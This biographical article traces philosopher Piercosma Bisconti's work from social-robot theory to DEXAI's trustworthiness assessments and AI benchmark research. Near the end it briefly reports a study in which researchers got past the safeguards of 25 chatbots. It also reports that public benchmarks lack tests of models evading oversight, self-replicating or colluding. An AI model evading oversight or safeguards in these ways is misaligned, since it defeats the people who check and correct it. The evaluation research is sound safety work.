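# Piercosma Bisconti: from the philosophy of social robots to European AI standards

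## Who Piercosma Bisconti is, and his training in Rome and Pisa

Piercosma Bisconti, who also publishes as Piercosma Bisconti Lucidi, is an Italian philosopher of technology. His early research dealt with social robots, machines that interact with people through social cues such as speech, gesture or facial expression. He later co-founded DEXAI – Artificial Ethics, an AI ethics and compliance company in Rome. He is also a project leader on the AI Trustworthiness Framework, a set of draft European standards that should help companies comply with the European Union's AI law. Routledge published his book *Hybrid Societies* in 2024.

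Z/Yen's *Dr Piercosma Bisconti On The Social Frontiers Of Generative AI*, the page for a podcast of 16 March 2026, describes him as a co-founder of DEXAI, a leader of the work on the Framework and Of Counsel at Aiternalex. Law firms use the title "Of Counsel" for an adviser who is neither a partner nor an ordinary employee. Aiternalex is a legal and strategic advisory firm that opened in Rome in 2022 and whose fields include AI, data, privacy and blockchain, according to *Aiternalex*, an entry in the company index kept by CodeX, Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics. Bisconti has also been a researcher at CINI, Italy's National Interuniversity Consortium for Computer Science. He gave CINI as his affiliation, with a DEXAI email address, in a 2024 philosophy paper. The Z/Yen biography doesn't mention CINI, so he may no longer hold that post.

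The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, which the EU amended in 2026. It sets its strictest product requirements for AI systems in certain "high-risk" uses, but states them in general terms. Harmonised standards supply the detail. European standards organisations write them at the European Commission's request, and the EU then cites them in its Official Journal. If a product follows a cited standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called the presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, draft the AI standards in a joint technical committee called JTC 21.

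### Philosophy in Rome, among roboticists

Bisconti entered the School for Advanced Studies at Sapienza University of Rome in 2016 as a philosophy student. His thesis there was titled "The Social Robot as a Significant Other", according to Sapienza's *Bisconti Lucidi Piercosma*. In psychology, a significant other is a person whose regard helps form someone's sense of who they are, so the title raises the question of whether a machine could play that role.

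He worked with engineers early on. In 2018 he published a conference paper on companion robots with Daniele Nardi, a roboticist at Sapienza. In 2021 the two published a study with three colleagues on how older people perceive a robot that trains them.

He also began teaching in 2018, at the Swiss technical university EPFL and at Sapienza, where he lectured until 2021. In 2020 he lectured at the European University of Rome and coordinated its first-level master's course on the law and ethics of emerging technologies. In Italy, a first-level master is a vocational course open to people with a bachelor's degree, not the two-year degree that leads to a doctorate. In 2021 he also taught at Tor Vergata, another university in Rome, and gave a robotics course at Experis Corporate Academy.

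Alongside his teaching, Bisconti worked in applied ethics. From 2020 to 2021 he was a researcher at CyberEthics Lab, where he studied the social impact of new technologies for projects under Horizon 2020, then the EU's research programme. In the same line of work, he published a method called SAT in 2022 with Antonio Carnevale and others. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, the method combines qualitative and quantitative techniques to assess whether people will accept an AI-based technology. According to a short biography on OpenWebSearch.eu, Bisconti has also served as an ethics officer at ERCEA, the agency that runs the European Research Council's grants, and as ethics manager on several EU research projects.

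### The doctorate at Sant'Anna

Bisconti received his doctorate from the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa. In his thesis, *Socio-Technical Hybrid Societies* (Bisconti Lucidi, 2022), he argued that sociality is a property of a whole system of people and machines. The thesis is dated 19 December 2022.

Barbara Henry supervised the thesis. She has been full professor of political philosophy at Sant'Anna since 2002, and in 2017 she became coordinator of Bisconti's doctoral programme. That year she also became affiliated with the school's robotics department, where she taught philosophy of technology to doctoral students. Her *Curriculum vitae* lists a book on the passage "from Golem to cyborgs", several articles that separate posthumanism from transhumanism, and a 2018 article on what relational psychoanalysis can offer political philosophy. Bisconti's thesis also draws on relational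 psychoanalysis, borrowing tools from Jessica Benjamin, a leading figure in the field, as well as from Donald Winnicott and Jacques Lacan. Henry may have pointed him towards it, but his 2018 paper with Nardi had the phrase "hallucinatory danger" in its title, so he was already thinking about robots in psychological terms before his work in Pisa.

David Gunkel and Federica Russo sat on the thesis committee. Gunkel is an American philosopher who holds that a robot's moral standing depends more on how people relate to it than on what goes on inside it. Bisconti knew this "social-relational" approach well and had used the term in the title of a 2020 paper on sexual robots. Russo is a philosopher of science and technology. Their committee membership alone doesn't show that either of them taught him. Bisconti later worked with Russo, and their 2024 paper with McIntyre, *Synthetic Socio-Technical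 Systems*, extended the vocabulary of the thesis to generative AI.

Bisconti's doctorate is formally a PhD in Human Rights and Global Politics, but biographies disagree about its field. Z/Yen gives political philosophy, OpenWebSearch.eu gives technology ethics, and an Italian speaker's page, *Mr Piercosma Bisconti*, gives philosophy of technology. Political philosophy is the best short name for the degree, because Sant'Anna classed the thesis under SPS/01, the code Italian universities use for that field. Philosophy of technology is a fair description of the subject, and Bisconti chose both terms as keywords. Technology ethics fits less well. The thesis discusses one well-known ethical complaint, that social robots deceive their users, but most of it concerns how machines change societies and relationships, and ethics is not among its keywords.

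His other writing from those years helps explain the political label, which may seem odd for a specialist in robots. With Davide Orsitto, a colleague at Sant'Anna, he wrote about the automation of work and the role of innovation and inequality in political polarisation. He wrote on his own about Italy's post-pandemic recovery plan, whose digital policy he described in his title as a transition without a strategy.

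### A method for mixed research teams

Orsitto was also one of ten co-authors on the most collaborative work from Bisconti's time in Pisa, *Maximizing team synergy in AI-related interdisciplinary groups* (Bisconti, Orsitto and colleagues, 2022). The paper proposed a procedure for research teams that bring together engineers, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists. The group was itself such a team, with six members from Sant'Anna's institute of law, politics and development, two from its institute for communication and information technologies, two from its BioRobotics Institute, and one from the Bruno Kessler Foundation and the University of Trento. The article credits the concept to Bisconti alone.

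The group submitted the article in June 2021, two months after the Commission published its first proposal for the AI Act, and their argument starts from a gap in that proposal. Experts appointed by the Commission had earlier drawn up a checklist for trustworthy AI, and the European Parliament had endorsed self-assessment based on it, but the Commission's proposal dropped the reference to the checklist. In the group's view, this left organisations with a duty to assess their own high-risk systems and no specific guidance on how to do it. They would need teams with mixed expertise, and nobody had worked out how such teams should proceed.

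The best-known existing method for building values into technology was value-sensitive design, in which designers identify the people and values that a system affects, study those people's views, and then adapt the technical features. Bisconti and colleagues did not want to replace it, but they objected that it assumes a team whose members understand one another. In practice, they argued, engineers tend to see ethical review as a formal hurdle, while social scientists often have a poor grasp of the technology they are judging. They gave an example from Bisconti's own field. Philosophers and sociologists spent years debating whether social robots would deceive users about being machines, although the group thought the robots of the day were incapable of this. The debate turned only later to the more likely problem of users deceiving themselves.

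The remedy is a four-phase focus group in which members tell one another how they imagine the technology working and what they expect from it.

The team first defines a "hypothesis space", a machine learning term for the set of possible solutions from which a training algorithm picks one. Here, each discipline sets out what it would count as a solution. A data scientist includes every existing technology that can do the task, an ethicist only those that can do it without violating the chosen values, and a lawyer only those that the law allows. The team then works within the overlap of these sets.

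Members then build a common lexicon by mapping the different meanings they attach to key words such as "transparency", so that nobody wrongly assumes the others mean the same thing by a word. They need not agree on one meaning for each word, as long as everyone knows how the meanings differ.

In the third phase, the team builds a scenario around one concrete use of the technology, because people can easily agree on an abstract idea while each understanding it differently. They consider how the system will be used, what harm it might do and what benefits they expect. Each member then writes down performance indicators, the measures they would use to judge whether the system is a success.

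Finally, the team compares the indicators. If they are consistent, the preparatory work is over and design can begin. If they are still ambiguous or conflict, the team goes back to the hypothesis space and starts again.

Bisconti and colleagues considered how the idea would have applied to two criminal justice tools. COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, had been heavily criticized for racial bias, and outsiders could not inspect its workings. Bisconti and colleagues argue that a mixed team would have seen the need for an interpretable model. Britain's HART did use an interpretable model, with 34 variables that included gender and two forms of postcode, but it had a problem with feedback. Police discover more crime where they patrol more, which raises the recorded crime rate. The algorithm then rates people from that area as riskier, and the higher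 crime rate draws in even more police. Sociologists have long known about such self-fulfilling prophecies, so a team with a sociologist would have had a better chance of spotting the problem before anyone used the system.

This is plausible, but critics had already found the faults in both tools, and it is easy to say in hindsight that the right group of people would have noticed them. A real test would give the procedure to only one of two comparable teams, with a system whose defects neither team knew. The group promised to report an applied case from a laboratory in later work, but PhilPeople's list of Bisconti's publications, which runs to 2024, includes no such study.

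The article's procedure also has no threshold for how much agreement is enough, and no guidance for a team that finds no overlap between its disciplines, which is a real possibility when a lawyer and an engineer start far apart. Coherent indicators show only that the members understand one another, and they could still agree on a bad system.

Still, the article shows that Bisconti was interested in the practical side of regulation well before the AI Act became law. In 2021 he was already asking how assessors could evaluate an AI system using a procedure that others could repeat. The group was troubled by a lack of guidance, and harmonised standards now have to supply guidance of much the same kind.

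The article's other field of application was social robots. For instance, a gender studies specialist could warn designers during the scenario phase about the link between a robot's physical features and the gender role people assign to it. Bisconti had written a workshop paper on this subject with Giulia Perugia in 2021.

Marianna Capasso, one of the co-authors from the BioRobotics Institute, joined him again for a workshop at Robophilosophy 2022, held in Helsinki from 16 to 19 August. The workshop, described in *Social Robots Between Trust and Deception* (Dario, Ciuti and colleagues, 2022), was about how social robots might affect trust in human institutions and practices. The other organisers were Paolo Dario and Gastone Ciuti, engineers at the BioRobotics Institute, and Alberto Pirni, a philosopher who had edited a handbook of political philosophy with Henry. Like the doctorate, the workshop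 combined robotics and political thought. Bisconti also has a paper in the conference volume on "sociomorphing", a term that Johanna Seibt, one of the volume's editors, uses for perceiving social capacities in a non-human agent without taking them to be human ones.

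## Research on social robots and human relationships

Throughout his work on robots, Bisconti worries that people who get used to a machine that never resists them may become worse at dealing with people who do. He first described this worry in a paper about robots for the elderly, and later based a theory of society on it.

### Companion robots and the deception objection

In *Companion Robots*, Bisconti Lucidi and Nardi (2018) began with five common worries about robots that keep elderly people company: less human contact, a sense of being objectified, loss of privacy, loss of freedom, and deception, which critics linked with infantilisation. They set aside contact, privacy and freedom as problems that existed before robots, leaving objectification and deception. Nursing home residents, for example, were already lonely without robots, and smartphones already threaten privacy.

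The deception objection is that it is wrong to comfort people with feelings a robot only simulates. Robert and Linda Sparrow raised it in 2006, arguing that people want to be loved and cared for, not merely to believe that they are.

Bisconti and Nardi replied that the critics were comparing robots with a pure kind of human care that does not exist. Custom, religion, family duty and unconscious motives all shape how people look after one another, and carers neither choose nor fully understand these influences. A woman might devote herself to an unrelated elderly person who looks and behaves like her dead mother. Her devotion is partly aimed at someone else, so by the critics' standard it would be deceptive too. If she counts as sincere because she doesn't know why she acts as she does, then ignorance of one's own motives is what makes care ethical, and a robot, which has no awareness of its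 behaviour, could not deceive anyone either.

This reply is weak because mixed motives are not feigned ones. The woman feels something for the person in front of her, whatever the cause, while the robot feels nothing. The Sparrows cared about whether the belief "I am cared for" is true, and hidden causes don't make it false. In a related dispute, some philosophers have used the work of the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described everyday conduct as a kind of performance, to argue that people can be friends with robots. Coggins (2025) firmly rejects this reading in *Friends are not "electric" (characters)*.

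Bisconti and Nardi saw the danger as "hallucination" rather than deception. They used the term more broadly than its clinical sense, to describe a person giving someone or something meanings that come from elsewhere, such as personal psychology, culture or past experience. They took an example from Sherry Turkle, a researcher on people's relationships with machines, who had described an elderly man treating a robot as his ex-wife. A human companion would have resisted that role to some extent. The robot could not, but unlike an ordinary object, it responded to him. Bisconti and Nardi feared that people would come to prefer such company to human friends.

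They argued that the robot offers no resistance because it lacks a "horizon of meaning", the background of culture and experience through which a person understands words. When someone says "I fell in love", a friend understands it through their own experience of love, and the slight mismatch makes the speaker feel they are talking to another person. A robot can only return the user's own meanings. Making it better at learning them would increase the danger, because it would then act out the role of the ex-wife instead of passively accepting it.

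This fits poorly with their dismissal of the deception objection, because the Sparrows were complaining about very nearly the same thing, that a robot's loving words mean nothing to the robot. Massa, Bisconti and Nardi (2022) later pointed out in *The Psychological Implications of Companion Robots* that Turkle's man also knew his robot was a toy. That weakens the charge of deception, but it also makes "hallucination" a strong word for what may have been play.

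### Sexual robots and the missing mechanism

Whether habits formed with a robot carry over to people was already a central question in the debate about sexual robots. The philosopher John Danaher had broken the usual case against these robots, the symbolic argument, into three steps. First, the robots represent ethically problematic sexual norms, for instance by offering a female body for use without consent. Second, if they do, developing or using them will have bad consequences. Third, society should therefore probably do something about them.

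In *Will Sexual Robots Modify Human Relationships?* (2021), Bisconti objected that nobody had explained how behaviour with sexual robots would spread to relationships between people. Some critics of the robots seemed to assume that repetition is enough to form a habit, but an actor who plays a murderer every night for weeks doesn't become one. Defenders pointed out that violent video games had not produced the expected violence, but they couldn't explain why behaviour does spread from one setting to another in other cases. Danaher had concluded that nobody could predict the outcome and that society should treat the robots as an experiment. Bisconti wanted a rule for telling when behaviour spreads and when it doesn't. Bisconti Lucidi and Piermattei had earlier tried to explain the transfer in *Sexual Robots* with a concept they called "subjective reference", and Bisconti now proposed "objectual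 mediation".

A situation is mediated, in this sense, when constraints limit or channel what people can do to satisfy a desire. The object may impose them, as when someone with a single bottle of water in the desert has to ration it. Society may also impose them, as boxing does by giving aggression rules. People can also redirect a desire towards a symbol, for example by tearing up a photograph of a former partner, knowing this won't harm the partner. The more mediation there is, the less likely the behaviour is to spread, so the actor is safe because a play is clearly fiction.

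Sexual robots offer much less mediation. Kathleen Richardson, who campaigned against them, had likened their use to buying sex, which she considers degrading. Bisconti thought the comparison understated the problem, because a robot's owner has nobody to negotiate with. As the client experiences it, buying sex involves agreeing terms with another person, and so accepting that this person is not wholly at his disposal.

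To explain what might carry over, Bisconti turned to Donald Winnicott's account of infancy, in which an infant at first does not distinguish the mother it imagines from the real one. When it rages at her and she survives, neither giving in nor retaliating, it learns that she is separate from its fantasy and begins to learn to bear frustration. Bisconti argued that a sexual robot could reverse this process, because it responds like a person but is always available, like an object. Its user may come to expect the same availability from people.

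Bisconti thought that the robots' clumsiness still provided some mediation, but that engineers would gradually remove it. He therefore suggested keeping the robots in dedicated venues, where the fiction would have a clear boundary, instead of selling them for home use. He also supported a consent function that would make a robot stop interacting if its user became violent.

The familiar cases can be classified by their degree of mediation, but Bisconti already knew how those cases had turned out, and he gave no way to measure mediation in a new one. Sexual robots could be classified either way. He assumed that users treat the robot as a symbol of a human being, which seems to be the kind of displacement that should prevent transfer. He answered that displacement weakens as the symbol comes to resemble the real thing. That may be right, but he had no data on robot users to support it. He also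 acknowledged that he had written from a male perspective about female-looking robots, and that his conclusions did not cover people who are attracted to robots because they are machines.

### Unintended signals in conversation

The same concern applies to robots that only talk. In *How Robots’ Unintentional Metacommunication Affects Human-Robot Interactions*, Bisconti (2021) argued that people interpret a robot's missing smile, and that it changes the meaning of everything around it. He disagreed with researchers who thought a missing smile or a badly timed glance simply made a robot a little less social.

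Bisconti took this idea from the psychologist Paul Watzlawick, who held that it is impossible not to communicate. In Watzlawick's theory, every message has content and also conveys how the speaker sees the relationship, a second level called metacommunication. Robots have no intentions to convey, so Bisconti reworded the principle to say that humans cannot help interpreting what a robot does as metacommunication.

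In one of Bisconti's examples, someone offends a friend, who looks away sadly. By doing so, the friend defines the remark as unacceptable without saying a word. The speaker can confirm this definition by apologising, or deny it by saying that she doesn't care. She can also tell the friend that he looks stressed and must be working too hard. Bisconti calls this third response disconfirmation, because she neither accepts nor disputes the complaint but acts as if he had never made it. A robot in her place would not understand why the friend had looked away, but he would still take whatever it did next as a reply. Similarly, Bisconti describes a person who holds out a hand to a robot and feels snubbed when it stays still, although nobody intended a snub.

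Over many conversations, the effect depends on which kind of reply is most common. Constant denial will probably end the relationship. Constant disconfirmation can be deeply disturbing, but only within a close emotional bond, which Bisconti found hard to imagine with the robots of the time. He was more concerned about constant confirmation, which lets the user alone define the relationship. Following Jessica Benjamin, he argued that partners in a healthy relationship take turns defining it. A person whom nobody contradicts ends up isolated, because recognition only counts when it comes from someone that person also recognises.

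Users know that a robot is a machine and can make allowances for it. Bisconti accepted that they do so with crude robots, but expected them to do it less as robots became more humanlike. He cited a study by Serholt in which children expected a humanoid robot to understand their intentions as a teacher would. When it failed, either the children tried to compensate or the interaction broke down. The study supports his view only in part, because the children who compensated were making allowances. Bisconti called for experiments on how a humanlike design affects users' expectations.

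### An experiment without results

The 2022 paper with Nardi and the psychologist Nicoletta Massa proposed a test of the wider theory. Massa and colleagues used the term "passive collusion" for a robot's inability to refuse the role its user projects onto it. To explain how the effects might reach human relationships, they compared robots with virtual reality, which therapists use to treat phobias because what patients learn in a simulation can carry over into life. They thought robots might have a stronger effect, since no headset marks where the simulation begins and ends. But in therapy a professional also guides the patient, so the comparison gives limited support to the idea that unguided use of robots would change people.

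For the experiment, participants would exercise every day for 14 days with NAO, a small humanoid robot. The robot would praise one group constantly and stay neutral with the other. Before and after the two weeks, each participant would meet a human trainer who deliberately gave negative feedback, while sensors measured signs of stress such as heart rate, blood pressure and muscle tension. Massa and colleagues predicted that the praised group would react more strongly at the second meeting than at the first, and that the neutral group would change little.

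They reported no results, only a plan to run the experiment later, and none of the publications that PhilPeople lists up to 2024 presents findings from it. Even a positive result could not have shown that robots pose a special danger, because two weeks of praise from a human trainer might have the same effect and the experiment had no comparison group to test this. The researchers expected such a short trial to affect only how participants took criticism of their exercise, not how they handled frustration in general.

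### The thesis: sociality belongs to systems

In his doctoral thesis, *Socio-Technical Hybrid Societies*, Bisconti placed these one-to-one relationships within a theory of how societies change. Its first premise, that non-human actors help shape social life, comes from actor-network theory, which the French sociologist Bruno Latour helped develop. In actor-network theory, an actor is anything that makes a difference within a network of people and things, and researchers should not decide in advance that humans matter most. Johanna Seibt's idea of sociomorphing explains how a robot can shape social life without passing for human. People can respond to its social capacities as they do to an animal's.

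In *Sociomorphing and an Actor-Network approach to Social Robotics*, Bisconti and Possati illustrated the combination with a nursing home where two residents might stroke a robot together or talk about its behaviour. The robot then changes the relationship between the two residents, much as a pet changes the tone of voice people use with one another. Bisconti and Possati thought Seibt's approach was still too centred on humans, because it looked at one person with one robot and graded their interaction by its likeness to human behaviour. They proposed judging a robot by how much interaction it produces within a group and by how far it can lead the group. Paro, a robotic seal with few social abilities, does well on the first measure because it gets elderly people to interact with one another. Possati developed the criticism of Seibt further in *Negotiating Actors* (2024).

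The second premise is that social systems change as wholes. Here Bisconti drew on the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who described living things as systems that continually produce and maintain themselves. An outside event can disturb such a system, but the system's own structure determines how it changes. If societies work in a similar way, introducing a robot also changes the existing relationships, and nobody can predict how from the robot's design alone. *Understanding-by-Building Coexistence* (Damiano, 2025) also draws on Maturana, using his relational view of sociality to explain why social robots are becoming part of human life.

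Bisconti concludes that sociality is a property of a system rather than of each individual separately. He also concludes that humanlike interactions are, and always have been, only one kind of sociomorphic interaction. He expects researchers who study mixed systems of humans and machines to discover new forms of social action.

The first conclusion does not follow from the premises. A robot can change how residents treat one another, and the whole group can adjust to it, without the robot being social in the way the residents are. A fireplace can also bring people together without being social in that way. Actor-network theory can accept this comparison, since it may count even raindrops as actors, but it then needs another reason to single out social robots. Bisconti and Possati single them out because robots, unlike pets, can talk, and so enter society as "quasi-others". This makes likeness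 to humans important again. Jones, in *What makes a robot ‘social’?*, sides neither with roboticists who present robots as being like us nor with the actor-network practice of attributing agency to everyday objects. Bisconti and Carnevale (2022), in *Alienation and Recognition*, also sought a way out of the dispute between scholars who deny that people can interact socially with robots and those who accept an unequal form of sociality.

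In the second part of the thesis, Bisconti returned to individual relationships and psychoanalysis, which is in tension with the first part. If human interaction is only one kind of sociality among many, it is unclear why a relationship without resistance should count as a regression to infancy rather than one of the new forms of sociality he hopes to discover. He could answer that people need recognition from others whatever society they live in. But that would make individual psychology a standard for judging social systems, and the theory would then break less with human-centred thinking than it first appears to.

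### *Hybrid Societies* and agreeable chatbots

Bisconti's 162-page book *Hybrid Societies* covers mostly the same topics as his thesis. It moves from non-human actors and interactions unlike human ones to a theory of social systems, then to politics and personal relationships, and the last chapter is a research agenda. Bisconti widens the subject from social robots to "synthetic social agents" and offers a new way to evaluate how well social robots work, probably similar to the group measures he proposed with Possati. The book seems to have no independent scholarly reviews. Routledge quotes Matthew Dennis of Eindhoven University of Technology, who praises its "dazzling array of conceptual resources", but this is a promotional endorsement.

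The research soon extended to chatbots. In their 2024 paper on generative AI, Bisconti and colleagues described a shift from interacting through technologies to interacting with them. A social network carries messages between people, whereas a ChatGPT user converses with the system itself.

Bisconti returned to the subject in the March 2026 podcast. According to Z/Yen's summary, he reflected on how AI that always agrees with people might quietly change their relationships, emotional resilience and social skills. He also said that ChatGPT had brought AI into human social spaces in ways that earlier ethical frameworks had not fully anticipated.

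"Emotional resilience" is close to what he had earlier called the ability to manage relational frustration, but the cause of the problem is different. In 2021 he thought it "unthinkable" that even the most modern systems could understand what people leave implicit, and the robots he described confirmed their users' fantasies because they had no means of refusing. Chatbots can often understand what people imply, and they can disagree. If a chatbot always agrees, that is largely because of how its developers trained it, which they can change. His theory should also be easier to test on chatbots than on robots. Researchers could give two groups the same chatbot, have it contradict only one group, and then compare how both groups cope with a difficult person.

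## DEXAI and the research on trustworthy AI

Bisconti's theory of robots relied on things he had no way to measure, such as how clearly a situation is marked as fiction. In his later work, he and his colleagues tried to measure how much people trust an AI system and how well existing tests cover the risks that worry regulators. He did much of this at DEXAI, a company that sells such assessments.

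### From social acceptance to compliance scores

SAT, the method Bisconti helped to write at CyberEthics Lab, grew out of the lab's plans for a model to assess the social acceptance of 5G. Tangari, Occhipinti and Briguglio had described those plans, and two of them then worked with Bisconti on the method for AI. *SAT* (Occhipinti, Carnevale and colleagues, 2022) divided acceptance into four "bubbles", or clusters of values: the user's experience, social disruption, the effect on people's values, and trust. The method was intended to supplement the AI Act's risk-based approach, because people may refuse to use a system even if it poses little legal risk. The work was part of IMPULSE, an EU project on electronic identity in public services. The paper presented SAT as a conceptual model that still needed validation.

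DEXAI was operating by the end of 2022, when it added assessments of trustworthiness and social acceptance to its services. The SAT article came out in November of that year. In a profile on the Law Schools Global League website, the company described its core service as measuring how far a client complies with the law and with ethical principles for AI. It turns the results into numerical scores and thresholds that clients can include in their environmental and social reports. It also offers training and an external ethics officer, and in 2023 it was developing software to automate part of its work.

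DEXAI's core service checks a client's compliance with principles and rules, while SAT concerns acceptance, or how people respond to a technology. A single score is convenient for an annual report, but an average can look reassuring even when one group welcomes a system and another fears it. DEXAI's profile has too little detail about its acceptance assessments to show whether they follow SAT.

The company also won places in three EU-funded projects on AI ethics and legal compliance: ENGAGE, SOLARIS and LUCIA. LUCIA studies the causes of lung cancer, and its *DEXAI* page lists the company as the project's ethics partner. SOLARIS was about deepfakes, realistic videos that AI generates or alters, and their effect on democracy. *Deepfakes, Democracy, and the Ethics of Synthetic Media*, edited by Yousefi and others (2026), collects the SOLARIS results. Federica Russo, who was on Bisconti's thesis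 committee, co-wrote the introduction, and Daniele Nardi co-wrote a chapter on the technology. DEXAI's contribution included psychological research on trust.

Bisconti continued his academic work alongside the company. At CINI he belonged to the consortium's laboratory for AI and intelligent systems, and in 2025 he, Nardi and four others published a conference paper on the laboratory's work on responsible and reliable AI. Nardi has been his most regular collaborator. As of March 2026, Bisconti's entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Piercosma Bisconti Lucidi*, listed ten joint publications with Nardi. The earliest were about robots for elderly people, and most of the recent ones are about language models.

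### When trust and trustworthiness come apart

Scoring trustworthiness requires a definition, and the standards body ISO had defined it as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. In *A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness*, Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues (2024) objected to the word "ability", arguing that a system has its abilities whether or not anyone observes it, whereas trustworthiness is something an observer attributes to it. Bisconti and Nardi wrote the paper with Letizia Aquilino and Antonella Marchetti, psychologists at the Catholic University in Milan, with partial funding from SOLARIS.

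They define intrinsic trustworthiness as the share of the qualities needed for a task that a system really has. A robot that pours water needs qualities such as a working gripper, enough freedom of movement and computer vision. If it has three of four necessary qualities, its intrinsic trustworthiness is 0.75.

Observers can't see these qualities directly, so they infer them from behaviour. How trustworthy the robot seems therefore depends on how closely its movements match the observer's idea of how it should pour. If it jerks, people expect it to spill. Appearance matters too, because people expect more graceful movements from a humanlike robot than from an obviously mechanical one.

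Bisconti and colleagues expected three features of a system to shape these judgements. The first is transparency, how much people know about how the system works. The second is "agency locus", whether its rules seem to come from human programmers or from the machine's own learning. The third is human oversight, which they expected to make people feel more certain about a system. The evidence on transparency was mixed. Explanations often increase trust, but in a study by Kizilcec, too much information reduced it.

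With slightly simplified notation, the relation is:

P = (B / E) × exp(−γ × |B − E|)

T = 1 / (1 + |I − P|)

I is intrinsic trustworthiness, P is perceived trustworthiness and T is the overall score. B is the behaviour people observe and E is the behaviour they expect. The parameter γ sets the weight given to a mismatch between B and E.

Suppose E and γ are both 1. One robot has every quality it needs, so I is 1, but it moves clumsily, so B is only 0.5. Its P is then about 0.30, and its T is 0.59. Another robot has only half the necessary qualities, so I is 0.5, but it moves exactly as people expect. Its P is 1 and its T is 0.67, so it gets the higher score even though it is more likely to spill the water.

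A robot that can do nothing, and that people recognise can do nothing, scores even higher. I and P are both 0, so T is a perfect 1. T depends only on the gap between the two values, so it measures how accurately people judge a system, not how much the system deserves their trust. If I and P both lie between 0 and 1, T can't fall below 0.5. This accuracy is worth measuring, since people can trust a machine too much or too little, but a buyer would also need to know I.

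I is also difficult to calculate, because there is no agreed list of the qualities an AI system needs. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledged this and said researchers and standards bodies would have to draw up lists for particular uses. They also conceded that their formula describes one observer and one system at one moment. A doctor and a patient may expect different things from the same diagnostic tool, and their trust may depend on the hospital that runs it. The paper was purely theoretical and left experiments on transparency, agency locus and oversight for later.

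The SOLARIS research on deepfakes produced data on perceived trustworthiness. *Development and Validation of the Perceived Deepfake Trustworthiness Questionnaire* (Plohl, Mlakar and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in a 2025 journal issue, presents a questionnaire that measures how authentic a deepfake seems to a viewer. Bisconti and Aquilino were among its five authors. The team began with 419 possible items, drawn from earlier studies, interviews, surveys and an AI tool. They discarded most of these, partly on the advice of 13 experts, then tested the questionnaire on 733 people in English, Italian and Slovene. The final version has 22 items.

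The main result was that people judge content, including whether the message is plausible and the source credible, separately from presentation, such as the voice, the face and the picture quality. A fake politician who expresses the real one's usual views may score well on content even if the lips are out of sync with the words.

Plohl, Smrke and colleagues (2026), in *The Psychology of Deception*, reported that older people rated deepfakes higher on both counts, while conservatives and people who trusted the media more rated only the content higher. Teaching people to spot blurred faces may therefore do little for viewers who already find the message convincing. The questionnaire worked similarly enough in the three languages for researchers to compare these correlations, but they would need a stricter test before comparing average levels of trust between countries.

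### Icaro Lab and the gaps in AI benchmarks

DEXAI's research group, Icaro Lab, became widely known after a November 2025 study of 25 chatbots, in which its members sometimes got past the safeguards that normally block harmful requests. The study brought Bisconti international press coverage, including from the German broadcaster DW. The group, named after Icarus, combines engineering and computer science with linguistics and philosophy. Matteo Prandi and Marcello Galisai, two of Bisconti's regular co-authors there, also work at Sapienza. Federico Pierucci is a philosopher and doctoral candidate at Sant'Anna, and Marcantonio Bracale Syrnikov is also at VU Amsterdam. Francesco Giarrusso and Olga Sorokoletova, both also at Sapienza, have joined them on several papers, as have Nardi and his Sapienza colleague Vincenzo Suriani.

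Several of them had already worked together on a study of AI regulation. The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks", meaning severe harms on a European scale. A code of practice sets out how developers can meet these duties. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined whether the public benchmarks that developers commonly report could supply the evidence the code requires.

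They took their categories from the code, which lists 13 capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and 9 propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact). They then reviewed the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used. They chose five of these benchmarks, leaving out tests of pure coding or mathematics, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contained 194,955 questions, including 115,700 from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions, and 58,492 from BBQ, a test of social bias.

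There were too many questions to classify by hand, so the team used a language model. Human experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions with every capability and propensity each one tested. Three models then labelled the same sample, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team then used Gemini to label the whole collection.

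Most of the questions fell into a few categories. To stop MMLU from dominating the results, Prandi and colleagues calculated each category's share within each benchmark and then averaged the shares. Hallucination averaged 61.6%, unreliable performance 31.2% and discriminatory bias 17.2%. The shares total more than 100% because one question can count towards several categories. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or carry out AI research. None covered collusion or conflict between AI systems, and only five concerned autonomy.

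The code lists four systemic risks but does not specify which capabilities and propensities contribute to each. The team made these links themselves by working out how particular capabilities and propensities might combine to cause harm.

| Systemic risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the most closely related capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
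| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on knowledge of these threats |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive hacking |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

The figure for manipulation is misleadingly high. It consists mainly of questions about hallucination, and most of those are ordinary MMLU exam questions, included because a wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. The team added up the categories, so a question with two labels may also be counted twice. Even the tiny figure for loss of control is too high, because 813 of its 844 questions concern misalignment with human values, and Prandi and colleagues found that most of these test knowledge of ethical theories.

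Gemini's agreement with the experts does not show that the categories make sense, since both could apply the same questionable convention. The labelling was also uneven. Even a verbal description of a diagram counted as a test of handling images, yet only 16 MMLU questions were labelled as concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, although MMLU includes a virology exam.

The gaps also depend on the choice of benchmarks. The team found in its survey that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but the six benchmarks did not include them. The team also left out coding tests, which made it less likely to find questions related to AI research. Prandi and colleagues noted that developers also commission specialised and often confidential evaluations, but replied that these are not part of standard public reporting. Their study supports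 the conclusion that these six benchmarks cannot show compliance by themselves, but not that developers never test for the missing risks. The team recommended that regulators also look at other evidence, such as attempts by experts to make a model misbehave and monitoring of systems in use.

### Rules for groups of AI agents

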